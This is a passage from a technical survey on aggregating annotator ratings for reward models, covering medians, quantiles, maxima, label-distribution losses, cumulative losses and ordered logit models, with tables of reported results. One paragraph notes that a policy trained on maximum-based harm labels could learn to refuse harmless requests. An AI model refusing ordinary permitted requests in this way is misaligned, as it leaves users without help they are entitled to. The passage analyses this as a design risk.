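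Laslier (2018) argues in *The strange "Majority Judgment"* that choosing by the best median amounts to finding which half of the population to neglect to satisfy the other half. Balinski, in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, rejects this account of the method as "very strange". For harm ratings, Laslier's objection seems right in cases like C, where the raters who saw severe harm had no influence on the result.

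Another objection is the no-show paradox, in which extra support for an option makes it lose. Suppose three raters give response X helpfulness ratings of 1, 3 and 4 and response Y ratings of 2, 2 and 3. X wins, with a median of 3 to Y's 2. If two more raters prefer X and each give it a 1 and Y a 0, the medians become 1 for X and 2 for Y, so Y wins. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, reply that the paradox is impossible as a practical matter and can't occur at all with three grades. Their practical claim is about elections. Examples like this one are more realistic in annotation projects, where panels are tiny and developers routinely add raters to contested items.

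### Letting the highest harm ratings decide

On a harm scale, a developer may want a few high ratings to outweigh many low ones. The pinball loss shows what this implies about costs. If rating a response one category too low costs $c_{\text{low}}$ and rating it one category too high costs $c_{\text{high}}$, the best target is the quantile

$$\tau = \frac{c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{low}} + c_{\text{high}}}.$$

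The 90th percentile is the right summary if underestimating harm is nine times as bad as overestimating it. It can also implement a rule that no threshold on the mean could reproduce, such as blocking any response that at least 20% of raters call severe. With ten raters, the 90th percentile is the second-highest rating, which is 4 (severe) exactly when at least two of them chose 4.

Taking the maximum rating is the extreme case, because it treats missing a severe harm as worse than any amount of overestimation. Few developers would accept this for everyday chat, because a policy trained on such labels could learn to refuse harmless requests. The maximum makes more sense for a small panel of experts looking for something easy to miss, since one pharmacist may find a fatal drug interaction that four others overlook.

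The maximum is only as reliable as the rater who gave the highest rating. Balinski and Laraki count how many judges can move each order statistic. With $n$ raters, up to $n$ can raise the maximum by changing their own rating, but at most one can lower it. A single misclick can therefore set the label, and each additional rater makes this more likely.

The table shows the chance that a harmless response receives a label of 4 if each rater independently has a 2% chance of giving a 4 by mistake.

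| Rule | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 45% |
| 90th percentile | 6% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Adding raters makes the 90th percentile a better rule but the maximum a worse one. With fewer than ten raters, the two rules are identical because one person is more than 10% of the panel. A developer with three to five ratings per response can still estimate the 90th percentile by training on the individual ratings with the pinball loss, so that the model's estimate is based on many similar responses.

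The upward drift also affects honest ratings. If 5% of people would sincerely call a response severe, the maximum is 4 for 14% of three-person panels and 64% of twenty-person panels. Labels based on the maximum are therefore comparable only between responses with the same number of raters. If a project collected extra ratings where people disagree, contested responses would look more harmful just because more people rated them.

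### Two ways to score severity

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) scores medical answers from 0 to 5 for severity in each of six categories of risky language, including instructions about treatment, doses and how urgently to seek care. "Stop your insulin" scores 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. The overall risk is the highest score in any category, not the sum, because Doshi treats severity as ordinal.

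This is a maximum over kinds of harm, which is easier to defend than a maximum over raters. Dangerous advice about insulin is still dangerous even if the same answer has no errors about urgency. But raters scoring the same category are measuring the same thing, and the highest score may be a mistake. Doshi averages the scores of three AI judges within each category, which still assumes equal spacing. The result also depends on whether the averaging or the maximum comes first. If one judge gives the first category a 5, another gives the second category a 5, and all other scores are 0, averaging first gives an overall risk of 1.7. Taking each judge's maximum first and then averaging gives 3.3.

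An unreliable category can still distort a maximum over categories. Doshi measured the judges' agreement on severity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for four of the categories, but 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for mentions of high-risk medication. For the overall score it was only 0.48, which Doshi attributes to those two categories. The maximum is also the same whether an answer has one moderate risk or five, so Doshi reports the number of categories present separately.

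Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, use an average instead. They built a family of models that classify prompts and responses as safe or harmful in Southeast Asian contexts. To label the training data, they had a language model reason about each item ten separate times, each time choosing one of five levels from "safe" (0) to "harmful" (1) in steps of 0.25. Items with an average below 0.33 are labelled safe, those above 0.66 harmful, and the rest sensitive.

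If the invented ratings were ten such votes, A and B would both score 0.5 and count as sensitive. C would score 0.275 and count as safe, despite two votes for the most harmful level. When all the other votes are "safe", an item needs four "harmful" votes to become sensitive and seven to become harmful. This rule is reasonable for smoothing out one model's erratic reasoning, but it does not protect a minority of people well.

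Tasawong and colleagues compared the averaged scores with human judgments of severity. The correlation improved as they added reasoning passes and levelled off at around ten. This supports using several passes instead of one, but the researchers didn't compare the mean with a median or an upper quantile of the same votes.

### Which summary works best for an AI judge

The most direct comparison of these rules also comes from research on AI judges. A language model asked for a score from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each possible score. The usual practice is to keep only the mode, the most probable score. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested other summaries of the same probabilities in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*.

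The judge scored two responses separately, and the response with the higher summary value won. A correct choice earned 1 point, a tie 0.5 and a wrong choice 0. The table gives the resulting accuracy for judges that scored without first writing out their reasoning. MT-Bench is a set of human comparisons, limited here to those on which the human judges were unanimous.

| Summary | GPT-4o, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | GPT-4o, MT-Bench | Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench |
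|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84.0 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 71.9 |
| Median | 84.6 | 73.6 | 80.2 | 73.9 |
| 1st percentile | 84.3 | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| Rounded mean | 85.2 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Mean | 88.0 | 79.3 | 83.2 | 81.5 |
| Risk-averse mean | 88.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 81.4 |

The 1st percentile gives a response a low score if the judge assigns at least a 1% probability to a low score. On a quality scale, this serves the same purpose as an upper quantile on a harm scale. The 1st percentile beat the median in three of the four columns, by as much as 5.3 points for Llama on MT-Bench.

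The risk-averse mean subtracts a penalty for probability below the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] - \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\mathbb{E}[X]-X,\,0)^2\right]}.$$

For harm, the equivalent rule adds a penalty for ratings above the mean. Of the invented responses, B then scores 3.41, C 2.43, A 2 and D 1, so the rule separates A from B and ranks both contested responses above the unanimous ones. Like the mean, it relies on distances between categories. Its advantage over the mean in the experiment was at most 0.6 points.

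Ties explain most of the accuracy gap between the mean and the mode. On RewardBench, the modes tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. The mean scored 72% and 69% on those pairs, while the mode scored 50% because a tie counts as half correct. Multiplying these differences by the share of tied pairs accounts for roughly 3.7 points of GPT-4o's 4.0-point gap and 6.7 of Llama's 7.1. When the modes didn't tie, they were about as accurate as the mean.

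As expected, a finer scale helped the median. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for scores from 1 to 99, its medians tied on 9% of pairs instead of 17%, and their accuracy rose to 85.2. The rounded mean reached 86.5, almost level with the mean, which slipped to 86.7. The mode fell to 81.7. One likely reason is that models assign extra probability to round numbers. In one test, GPT-4o assigned 18 times as much probability to a typical multiple of five as to the number next to it, so the most probable score can be far from where most of the probability lies.

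These results don't transfer directly to panels of people. The probabilities describe one model's uncertainty about its next word, whereas a panel's ratings come from people who may hold different values. On a sample of 1,000 HelpSteer2 responses, the spread of the judge's helpfulness scores correlated only weakly with the spread of the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for Llama. The accuracy figures also come from pairs with one accepted winner, so they can't show which summary works best for a divided panel. Wang and colleagues only scored existing responses and did not train a reward model or a policy on any of the summaries.

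## Training on the full distribution of ratings

Summaries such as the mean and median give the reward model a single number to learn for each response. A developer can instead train it to predict the whole rating distribution and choose a summary after training. The developer can also use the predicted shares directly, for example to block any response that at least 20% of people would call severe.

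### Label distribution learning

*Label Distribution Learning* (Geng, 2014) gave this kind of training its name and a general definition. Each training example $x$ has a number $d_x^y$ between 0 and 1, called a description degree, for every label $y$, and these numbers add up to 1. For instance, a photograph of a face may show surprise, fear and sadness in different proportions. Ordinary classification, in which each example has one correct label, is the special case where one degree is 1 and the others are 0.

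A description degree measures how much a label applies to an item, not the probability that the label is correct. If a face is partly surprised and partly afraid, both labels are correct. Rating shares can be read as either quantity, and training is the same under both readings. The 0.2 for "severe" in response C may mean that a fifth of people consider C severe, which suits cases where raters' judgements differ. It may also mean that C has one true category and there is a 20% chance that this category is "severe", which suits cases where raters make errors.

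The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes models that predict one number for the amount of disagreement from models that predict the full distribution of labels a whole population would give.

### Cross-entropy against a panel

A reward model of the second kind outputs one raw score $a_k$ for each category. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to 1, $q_k = e^{a_k}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. If $p_k$ is the share of the panel that chose category $k$, the cross-entropy loss is

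$$-\sum_k p_k \log q_k = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k} - \sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the panel's shares and the predicted ones. It is 0 when they match and positive otherwise. The second term is the entropy of the ratings, which doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence.

The table shows the targets that the four invented responses supply, with the lowest cross-entropy a model can reach on each.

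| Response | Target shares for categories 0 to 4 | Lowest cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.69 |
| C | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.2 | 1.09 |
| D | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A model that gives every category 20% has a cross-entropy of 1.61 on C, but only 0.52 of this is KL divergence. The rest is the entropy of the ratings, so a high loss on contested responses doesn't by itself indicate a bad model.

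The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is $q_k - p_k$. On response B, training raises the scores for 0 and 4 until each has half the probability. Squared error would move a single output towards 2, and absolute error would leave it unchanged anywhere between 0 and 4.

As with squared error, the developer can train on the individual ratings instead. A rater who chose category $k$ contributes a loss of $-\log q_k$, and the average over the panel is the cross-entropy above. Either way, three raters supply only a rough target for one response.

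A developer who already has a classifier trained on majority labels could keep it and adjust only its probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) compares this with training on the distribution, using comments rated as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying, and favours adjustment. The approach has a weakness for a response like C, which has the same majority label, 0, as a response everyone called harmless. Adjustment can make the classifier less confident in general, but it can recover C's minority ratings only if the majority labels of similar responses vary.

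### A loss that ignores order

Neither cross-entropy nor KL divergence uses the order of the categories. For example, all ten raters gave D a 1, but suppose one model predicts 80% for category 1 and 20% for category 2, and another puts the 20% on category 4 instead. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.22, although the second predicts that a fifth of people would call D severe. Entropy ignores order too. It is higher for C than for B, even though B's raters are as far apart as the scale allows.

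Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling*, give a similar example. Their reward model predicts shares for six categories, which combine three levels of helpfulness with a verdict of harmless or harmful. Suppose that 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless, and 10% find it moderately helpful and harmless. A model might wrongly predict that the 10% would call it unhelpful but harmless, or that they would call it unhelpful and harmful. The second error is much worse, but cross-entropy can't tell them apart. (Strictly, it is infinite for both, because both give no probability to a category that people chose.)

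Cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings, which wastes information when data is limited. If a rater gives a response a 3, other people are probably more likely to give it a 4 than a 0. But training on that rating lowers the predicted shares of 4 and 0 according only to how large each already is. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ignoring order does no harm, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted shares match the true shares of raters giving each rating.

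Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss that depends on the distance between categories. They chose a reward for each category by hand and used the difference between rewards as the distance. Unhelpful but harmless responses and helpful but harmful ones both have a reward of -1, so the loss doesn't penalize confusing them. Instead of collecting crowd ratings, the researchers had a commercial language model play annotators with different personas, so the experiments can't show how well the method predicts disagreement between people.

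### A classifier with five outputs

A distributional reward model outputs a distribution over scores instead of a single number. The simplest kind is a classifier over the rating categories. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the individual five-point helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, using KL divergence as the loss. They compared responses by the expected score of each one's predicted distribution. Calculating an expected score again treats the categories as evenly spaced.

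They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted share of the lowest rating by that of the highest. For a model that predicted the invented shares exactly, the product would be 0.25 for B, 0.12 for C and 0 for A and D. The measure uses only the ends of the 0-to-4 scale, so if half of a panel chose 1 and half chose 3, the product would be 0.

### A mean and a variance

Comparisons don't supply a rating distribution for each response, but Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed how to learn one anyway in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They start from hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

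In their illustration, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. Information about a grant for low-income students matters greatly to a few users and slightly annoys the others. Suppose 20% of users value it at 10 and the remaining 80% value it at -1. Its average value is 1.2, so a model trained on everyone's valuations would favour including it. But in a direct comparison, 80% of users would prefer a response that leaves it out.

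Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of beating the alternatives, if the comparisons cover all pairs equally. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. How much a person cares affects the ranking only if it changes which responses that person prefers.

Their mean-and-variance model outputs two numbers for each response, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution of rewards. The loss when response $a$ beats response $b$ is

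$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 2, the model predicts that $a$ wins 64% of the time. If they differ by 0.25 and both standard deviations are 0.5, it makes the same prediction. One pair of responses therefore can't show whether people disagree strongly or find the two about equally good. The model has to infer this from how each response fares against others, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when it can recover the true distribution.

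The researchers showed that the learned spread responds to real hidden context. They used a public dataset in which annotators had labelled half the data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and they never gave the models the criterion as an input. They then divided the variance of the predicted means by the sum of that variance and the average variance predicted for each response. A low value indicates a lot of hidden context. The value was 0.89 for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 0.77 for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 0.53 for one trained on both.

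Zhang and colleagues improved the model by training it on graded preferences. A reward difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. The training target is the share of annotators who gave each answer. This helps separate the two cases above. Where the standard deviations are 2, the model predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences in one direction or the other. Where they are 0.5, it predicts 49% ties and 5% significant preferences.

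The improved model also allows the two rewards to be correlated during training, because annotators tend to judge similar responses alike. To detect diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues calculate $|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$ and choose $\lambda$ using 500 separate examples. A low value means the spreads are large compared with the gap between the means.

### The Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model

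*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a probability to each of nine scores instead of fitting a bell curve. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model prompts a language model to rate a response from 1 to 9. It then rescales the probabilities that the language model assigns to the nine digits as its next word so that they add up to 1. This needs no extra output layer.

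Training uses comparisons. If $p_c(i)$ and $p_r(j)$ are the probabilities of score $i$ for the chosen response and score $j$ for the rejected one, the model maximises

$$P(s_c > s_r) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_c(i) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p_r(j).$$

When a little of the chosen response's probability moves from score $k$ to $k+1$, the probability that it scores higher than the rejected response rises in proportion to $p_r(k)$ and never falls. The loss therefore pushes chosen responses towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1.

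The formula uses the order of the scores and allows a distribution with two peaks, but comparisons may not reveal which response is polarised. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y. The model can fit this by always giving Y a 5 and giving X a 60% chance of a 9 and a 40% chance of a 1. It can fit the same data equally well by always giving X a 5 and giving Y a 60% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 9.

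Comparisons also don't determine what the scores mean in absolute terms, so Chen and colleagues added quality labels. Bad responses should score 1 to 3, normal ones 4 to 6 and good ones 7 to 9. Their method, Region Flooding Tuning, uses these labels to limit which combinations of scores count in training. When a good response beats a normal one, the method permits a triangular region of combinations that extends beyond those pairing a score of 7 to 9 with a score of 4 to 6. If only those combinations counted, every one would have the right winner, and training would not push the model to raise a 7 to a 9.

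Replacing the new loss with Bradley-Terry on identical 32-billion-parameter models lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The quality labels had mixed effects. At that model size, they raised the score on a benchmark of verifiable answers from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. Chen and colleagues suspect noise in the labels, most of which came from GPT-4o. With labels from human experts on role-play conversations, accuracy on pairs improved from 71.3% to 72.1%, or from 74.4% to 75.8% when the training data also included general preferences.

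The labels also reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy in classifying responses as bad, normal or good, from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points. This test assumes each response has one correct level, so it doesn't show whether the model's probabilities match the split of ratings when annotators disagree.

Chen and colleagues' training data contained little disagreement over which response was better. They averaged GPT-4o's scores across several criteria before assigning a quality level, and removed the pairs in which the chosen response had a lower level than the rejected one, which made up less than 0.1% of the data. Their main example of legitimate disagreement is two annotators who prefer the same response, but one rates the rejected response normal and the other rates it bad. In HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, by contrast, many annotators preferred opposite responses.

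### Predicting quantiles

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the pinball loss to learn a distribution of rewards. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness or honesty, linear models predict 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. A second network weights the attributes according to the prompt, and the final quantiles are weighted averages of the attributes' quantiles.

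Quantiles can represent raters who split into two camps. For response B, every quantile below the 50th percentile would be 0 and every quantile above it would be 4. However, averaging quantiles across attributes hides conflicts between them. If a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the weights are equal, every combined quantile is 0.5, so the final distribution looks unanimous.

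Dorka's model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka suggests that his model handles conflicting labels better, but the gap is small, and he leaves training on raw, conflicting annotations to future work. One of his eight sources of ratings is the original HelpSteer dataset, which has one annotator per response. The spread learned from such data reflects how much ratings vary between responses that the model represents similarly, which may differ from how much people disagree about a single response.

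### Detecting pairs that divide annotators

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest test of these ideas on human disagreement. They trained separate reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested each on 500 held-out examples. They trained the single-score models either on majority labels or on every annotator's label as a separate example.

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a single-score reward model should ideally give both similar rewards. A squared-error model trained on aggregated HelpSteer2 labels mostly did not do this. Its average reward gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on the diverging pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. A policy trained on such rewards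 would have nearly as much incentive to follow one side of a dispute as to follow a consensus.

AI judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

Two metrics then compared the single-score and distributional models:

- **Preference accuracy** is how often the model gives the higher reward to the response that an annotator chose. Zhang and colleagues counted every annotator's label, so no model can reach 100%. If two of three annotators prefer one response, the best possible accuracy on that pair is 67%.
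- **Divergence AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with significant preferences in both directions looks more divisive to the model than a randomly chosen pair with high agreement. Guessing gives 0.5. For single-score models, a smaller reward gap counts as more divisive.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
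|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Squared error, aggregated labels | – | – | 0.669 | 0.488 |
| Squared error, all labels | – | – | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded preferences | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
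| Five-way classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

All the single-score models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting divergence, even when trained on every label. The five-way classifier reached an AUROC of 0.648 on HelpSteer2, and its preference accuracy was only 0.010 to 0.024 lower than that of the single-score models. With 500 test examples, accuracy differences this small could easily be due to chance. The improvement in AUROC is more convincing because its standard error is about 0.04, assuming that about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 75 of the 500, diverge significantly, as in HelpSteer2 overall.

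An AUROC of 0.648 is still too low for reliable filtering. Suppose that 15 of every 100 pairs diverge, and that the divisiveness scores of diverging and agreed pairs follow normal distributions with equal variance. A threshold that catches half of the diverging pairs would also flag about 30% of the agreed pairs, so only about 23% of the flagged pairs would diverge.

The classifier was more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by how divisive five leading models' responses were. They then read the top 5% (50 prompts). For 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and another 8 were underspecified. These are plausible reasons for people to disagree, although the researchers don't report the same counts for lower-ranked prompts.

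### What a learned spread measures

A wide predicted distribution can reflect differences between raters, rater errors or the model's uncertainty. Suppose the model can't distinguish correct medical advice from advice with a dangerous mistake. If raters unanimously give half of these responses a 0 for harm and the other half a 4, the model minimizes cross-entropy by predicting a 50% chance of each rating for every response. This is the same distribution as response B's, even though the raters agreed on every response.

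Rater error also widens the distribution. If 10% of ratings are random choices among the five categories, the target for a unanimous response like A becomes 0.02, 0.02, 0.92, 0.02 and 0.02. A rule that blocks responses at 20% "severe" would still allow A, but a rule based on the 99th percentile would treat it as severe.

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible variation in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Dorka aims to model only the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise want the spread to represent hidden context rather than a shortage of data. But neither loss can enforce this, because a fault in a response that the model can't detect has the same effect on training as a difference between annotators. Chen and colleagues use the variance of their scores to measure the model's confidence, but also say that the distribution can capture annotator disagreement.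 Developers need to know which of these the variance represents, because more training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but not annotator disagreement.

Comparing predictions with repeated human ratings of the same responses tests them directly. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) made this comparison for predictions based only on item features and found a moderate positive correlation between predicted and observed variance. The predictions therefore contain some information about real disagreement, but not enough to replace a panel of annotators.

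### Two camps under one bell curve

A model that outputs only a mean and a variance has another problem, which better data can't solve. A normal curve fitted to response B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. If we round its values to the nearest category and assign anything outside the scale to the nearest end, it predicts shares of 23%, 17%, 20%, 17% and 23%. This puts more than half of the ratings in the three middle categories, which nobody chose.

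The variance does at least show that B is contested. In less extreme cases, the mean and variance can't tell consensus from a split:

| Ratings from ten people | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agree | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Two camps | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A classifier can represent both rows exactly. This may be one reason the classifier detected divergence better than the mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the classifier learned from ratings of individual responses and the mean-and-variance model learned from preferences between pairs.

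*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that flexible distributions are useful. It compares predicted distributions with the repeated 0-to-4 ratings in the version of HelpSteer2 that keeps every annotation. The model predicted distributions with several peaks more often when human ratings were more dispersed or polarised.

A flexible model can still miss polarisation. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* introduces an index of how strongly annotators take opposing positions. In three datasets, items with high values were harder to predict, and models often underestimated the opposition. The paper suggests assigning more annotators to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to those with strong consensus. If a developer uses a model to choose those items, some of the most polarised ones may receive too few ratings to reveal the split.

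## Cumulative losses and threshold models

A classifier with five outputs can represent any histogram of ratings on a five-point scale, but cross-entropy ignores the order of the categories. To account for that order, developers can use a loss that compares cumulative distributions. They can also use a model that gives each response one hidden score and divides the range of scores into categories with thresholds.

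### Comparing cumulative distributions

Let $F_k$ be the share of the panel that rated a response $k$ or lower, and let $G_k$ be the share that the model predicts. On a scale from 0 to $K$, the one-dimensional earth mover's distance is

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left|F_k - G_k\right|.$$

The earth mover's distance gets its name from picturing the two histograms as piles of earth. It is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. Work is the share moved times the number of categories it crosses. A net share of $|F_k-G_k|$ has to cross the boundary between $k$ and $k+1$, so the distance is the sum over all boundaries, $\sum_k |F_k-G_k|$. *Ordinal Label-Distribution Learning with Constrained Asymmetric Priors for Imbalanced Retinal Grading* (2025) equates this sum with the 1-Wasserstein distance.

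The ranked probability score (RPS) squares each gap:

$$\mathrm{RPS} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \left(F_k - G_k\right)^2.$$

Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with this sum. It is a sum of squares, not the square of the distance above, although they call it the squared earth mover's distance.

Cumulative log loss treats each boundary as a yes-or-no question (is the rating $k$ or lower?) and applies ordinary log loss to the answer:

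$$-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[F_k \log G_k + (1-F_k)\log(1-G_k)\right].$$

Kagrecha and colleagues, who also divide the sum by $K$, use a three-category example to show how the cumulative loss differs from ordinary log loss. In it, every annotator gives an item the highest rating, and two models each assign that rating a probability of 0.5%. One model puts 99% on the middle category and the other puts 99% on the lowest.

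| Prediction, lowest to highest category | Log loss | Cumulative log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 99%, 0.5% (near miss) | 5.30 | 2.65 | 0.99 |
| 99%, 0.5%, 0.5% (far miss) | 5.30 | 4.95 | 1.97 |

The invented harm ratings show the same effect on five categories. All ten raters gave response A a 2. A model that predicts 1 with certainty is wrong at one boundary, so its RPS is 1, while a model that predicts 0 with certainty is wrong at two, so its RPS is 2.

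Half the panel rated response B as 0 and half rated it as 4. If a prediction puts all its probability on one category, its cumulative probability is off by 0.5 at each of the four boundaries, so its RPS is 1 regardless of the category. Only a prediction that spreads probability across categories can have a lower RPS.

| Prediction | RPS on A | RPS on B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses 2 | 0 | 1 |
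| Everyone chooses 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone chooses 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 20% choose each category | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Half choose 0 and half choose 4 | 1 | 0 |

### Which target each loss leads to

The three losses behave differently when a developer trains on individual ratings instead of a panel's shares. Averaged over $n$ raters, the RPS splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_j\le k]-G_k\right)^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(F_k-G_k)^2+\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}F_k(1-F_k),$$

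where $\mathbf{1}[s_j \le k]$ is 1 if rater $j$ answered $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The last term doesn't depend on the model, so training still leads to the panel's cumulative distribution. Cumulative log loss has the same property.

The earth mover's distance lacks this property, because the absolute error at each boundary is lowest when the prediction matches the majority. Training on individual ratings therefore leads the model to predict the median with certainty. For response C, predicting 0 with certainty gives an average distance of 1.1 from the ten ratings, whereas predicting C's true shares gives 1.54. A developer who wants to use this loss should combine the ratings into shares first. This only partly helps with small panels, because the model still has to give similar responses similar predictions.

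As written, all three losses weight every boundary equally, so they assume equal steps. This assumption does less damage here than in a mean. If the model can match $F_k$ at every boundary, doing so minimizes its RPS whatever positive weights the developer gives the boundaries. The weights affect only how an imperfect model trades one error against another. Hou and colleagues also tried estimating the distances from the network's own features. On photographs sorted into age groups, the 15 to 20 group came out closer to the 25 to 32 group than to the 8 to 13 group.

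Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ordinal Label Distribution Learning*, gave that name to the task of predicting distributions over ordered labels. They propose three losses:

- **Cumulative absolute distance** is the earth mover's distance.
- **Quadratic form distance** compares every pair of categories, with a similarity of $1-|i-j|/K$ between categories $i$ and $j$. Wen and colleagues trained on its square, which works out to the RPS multiplied by $2/K$, so it is the same loss in another form.
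- **Cumulative Jensen-Shannon divergence** applies a symmetric relative of KL divergence to the cumulative distributions.

### The ordered logit

A threshold model starts from an account of how a rating arises. Suppose that a response has a harm score $u$ and that each rater perceives $u+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. A five-level scale has four thresholds, $\zeta_0 < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, and a rater answers $k$ or lower if the perceived harm is at most $\zeta_k$. Therefore

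$$P(S \le k) = P(\varepsilon \le \zeta_k - u) = \sigma(\zeta_k - u).$$

This is the ordered logit, which belongs to the family of ordinal regression models that the statistician Peter McCullagh set out in 1980. Ordered probit replaces the logistic error with a normal one. The probability of a single category is the difference between neighbouring values:

$$P(S=k) = \sigma(\zeta_k-u)-\sigma(\zeta_{k-1}-u),$$

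with the first term equal to 1 for the highest category and the second equal to 0 for the lowest. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed rating. It adjusts the thresholds together with the network that produces $u$. Since $u$ measures harm, the reward is $-u$.

The thresholds give the model a spacing that nobody has to choose. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\log\frac{P(S\le k)}{P(S>k)} = \zeta_k-u,$$

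so the gap between two thresholds is the gap between their log-odds. Suppose that a response with a score of 0 receives a 0 from half of raters, a 1 from 20%, and a 2, 3 or 4 from 10% each. The thresholds are then 0, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Category 1 covers 0.85 units of score, category 2 covers 0.54 and category 3 covers 0.81. For a response with a score of 1, the same thresholds predict shares of 27%, 19%, 13%, 17% and 23%.

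These widths are in units of rater error, and they depend on the error having the same logistic shape for every response.

Using $u$ in the reward also stretches the ends of the scale. If the share of raters choosing 4 rises from 50% to 59% and everyone else chooses 3, the mean rises by 0.09 and $u$ by 0.36. If the share rises from 90% to 99%, the mean again rises by 0.09, but $u$ rises by 2.40. Scores can grow without limit if the model places every training example between the correct thresholds, because multiplying all scores and thresholds by ever larger constants then keeps lowering the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this can happen in a threshold model of reward differences, and add regularisation, a penalty on large values, to prevent it.

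### The all-threshold loss

A developer can also penalise the score directly for being on the wrong side of a threshold. For a rating $s$, the logistic version of the all-threshold loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AT}} = \sum_{k<s} -\log\sigma(u-\zeta_k) + \sum_{k\ge s} -\log\sigma(\zeta_k-u).$$

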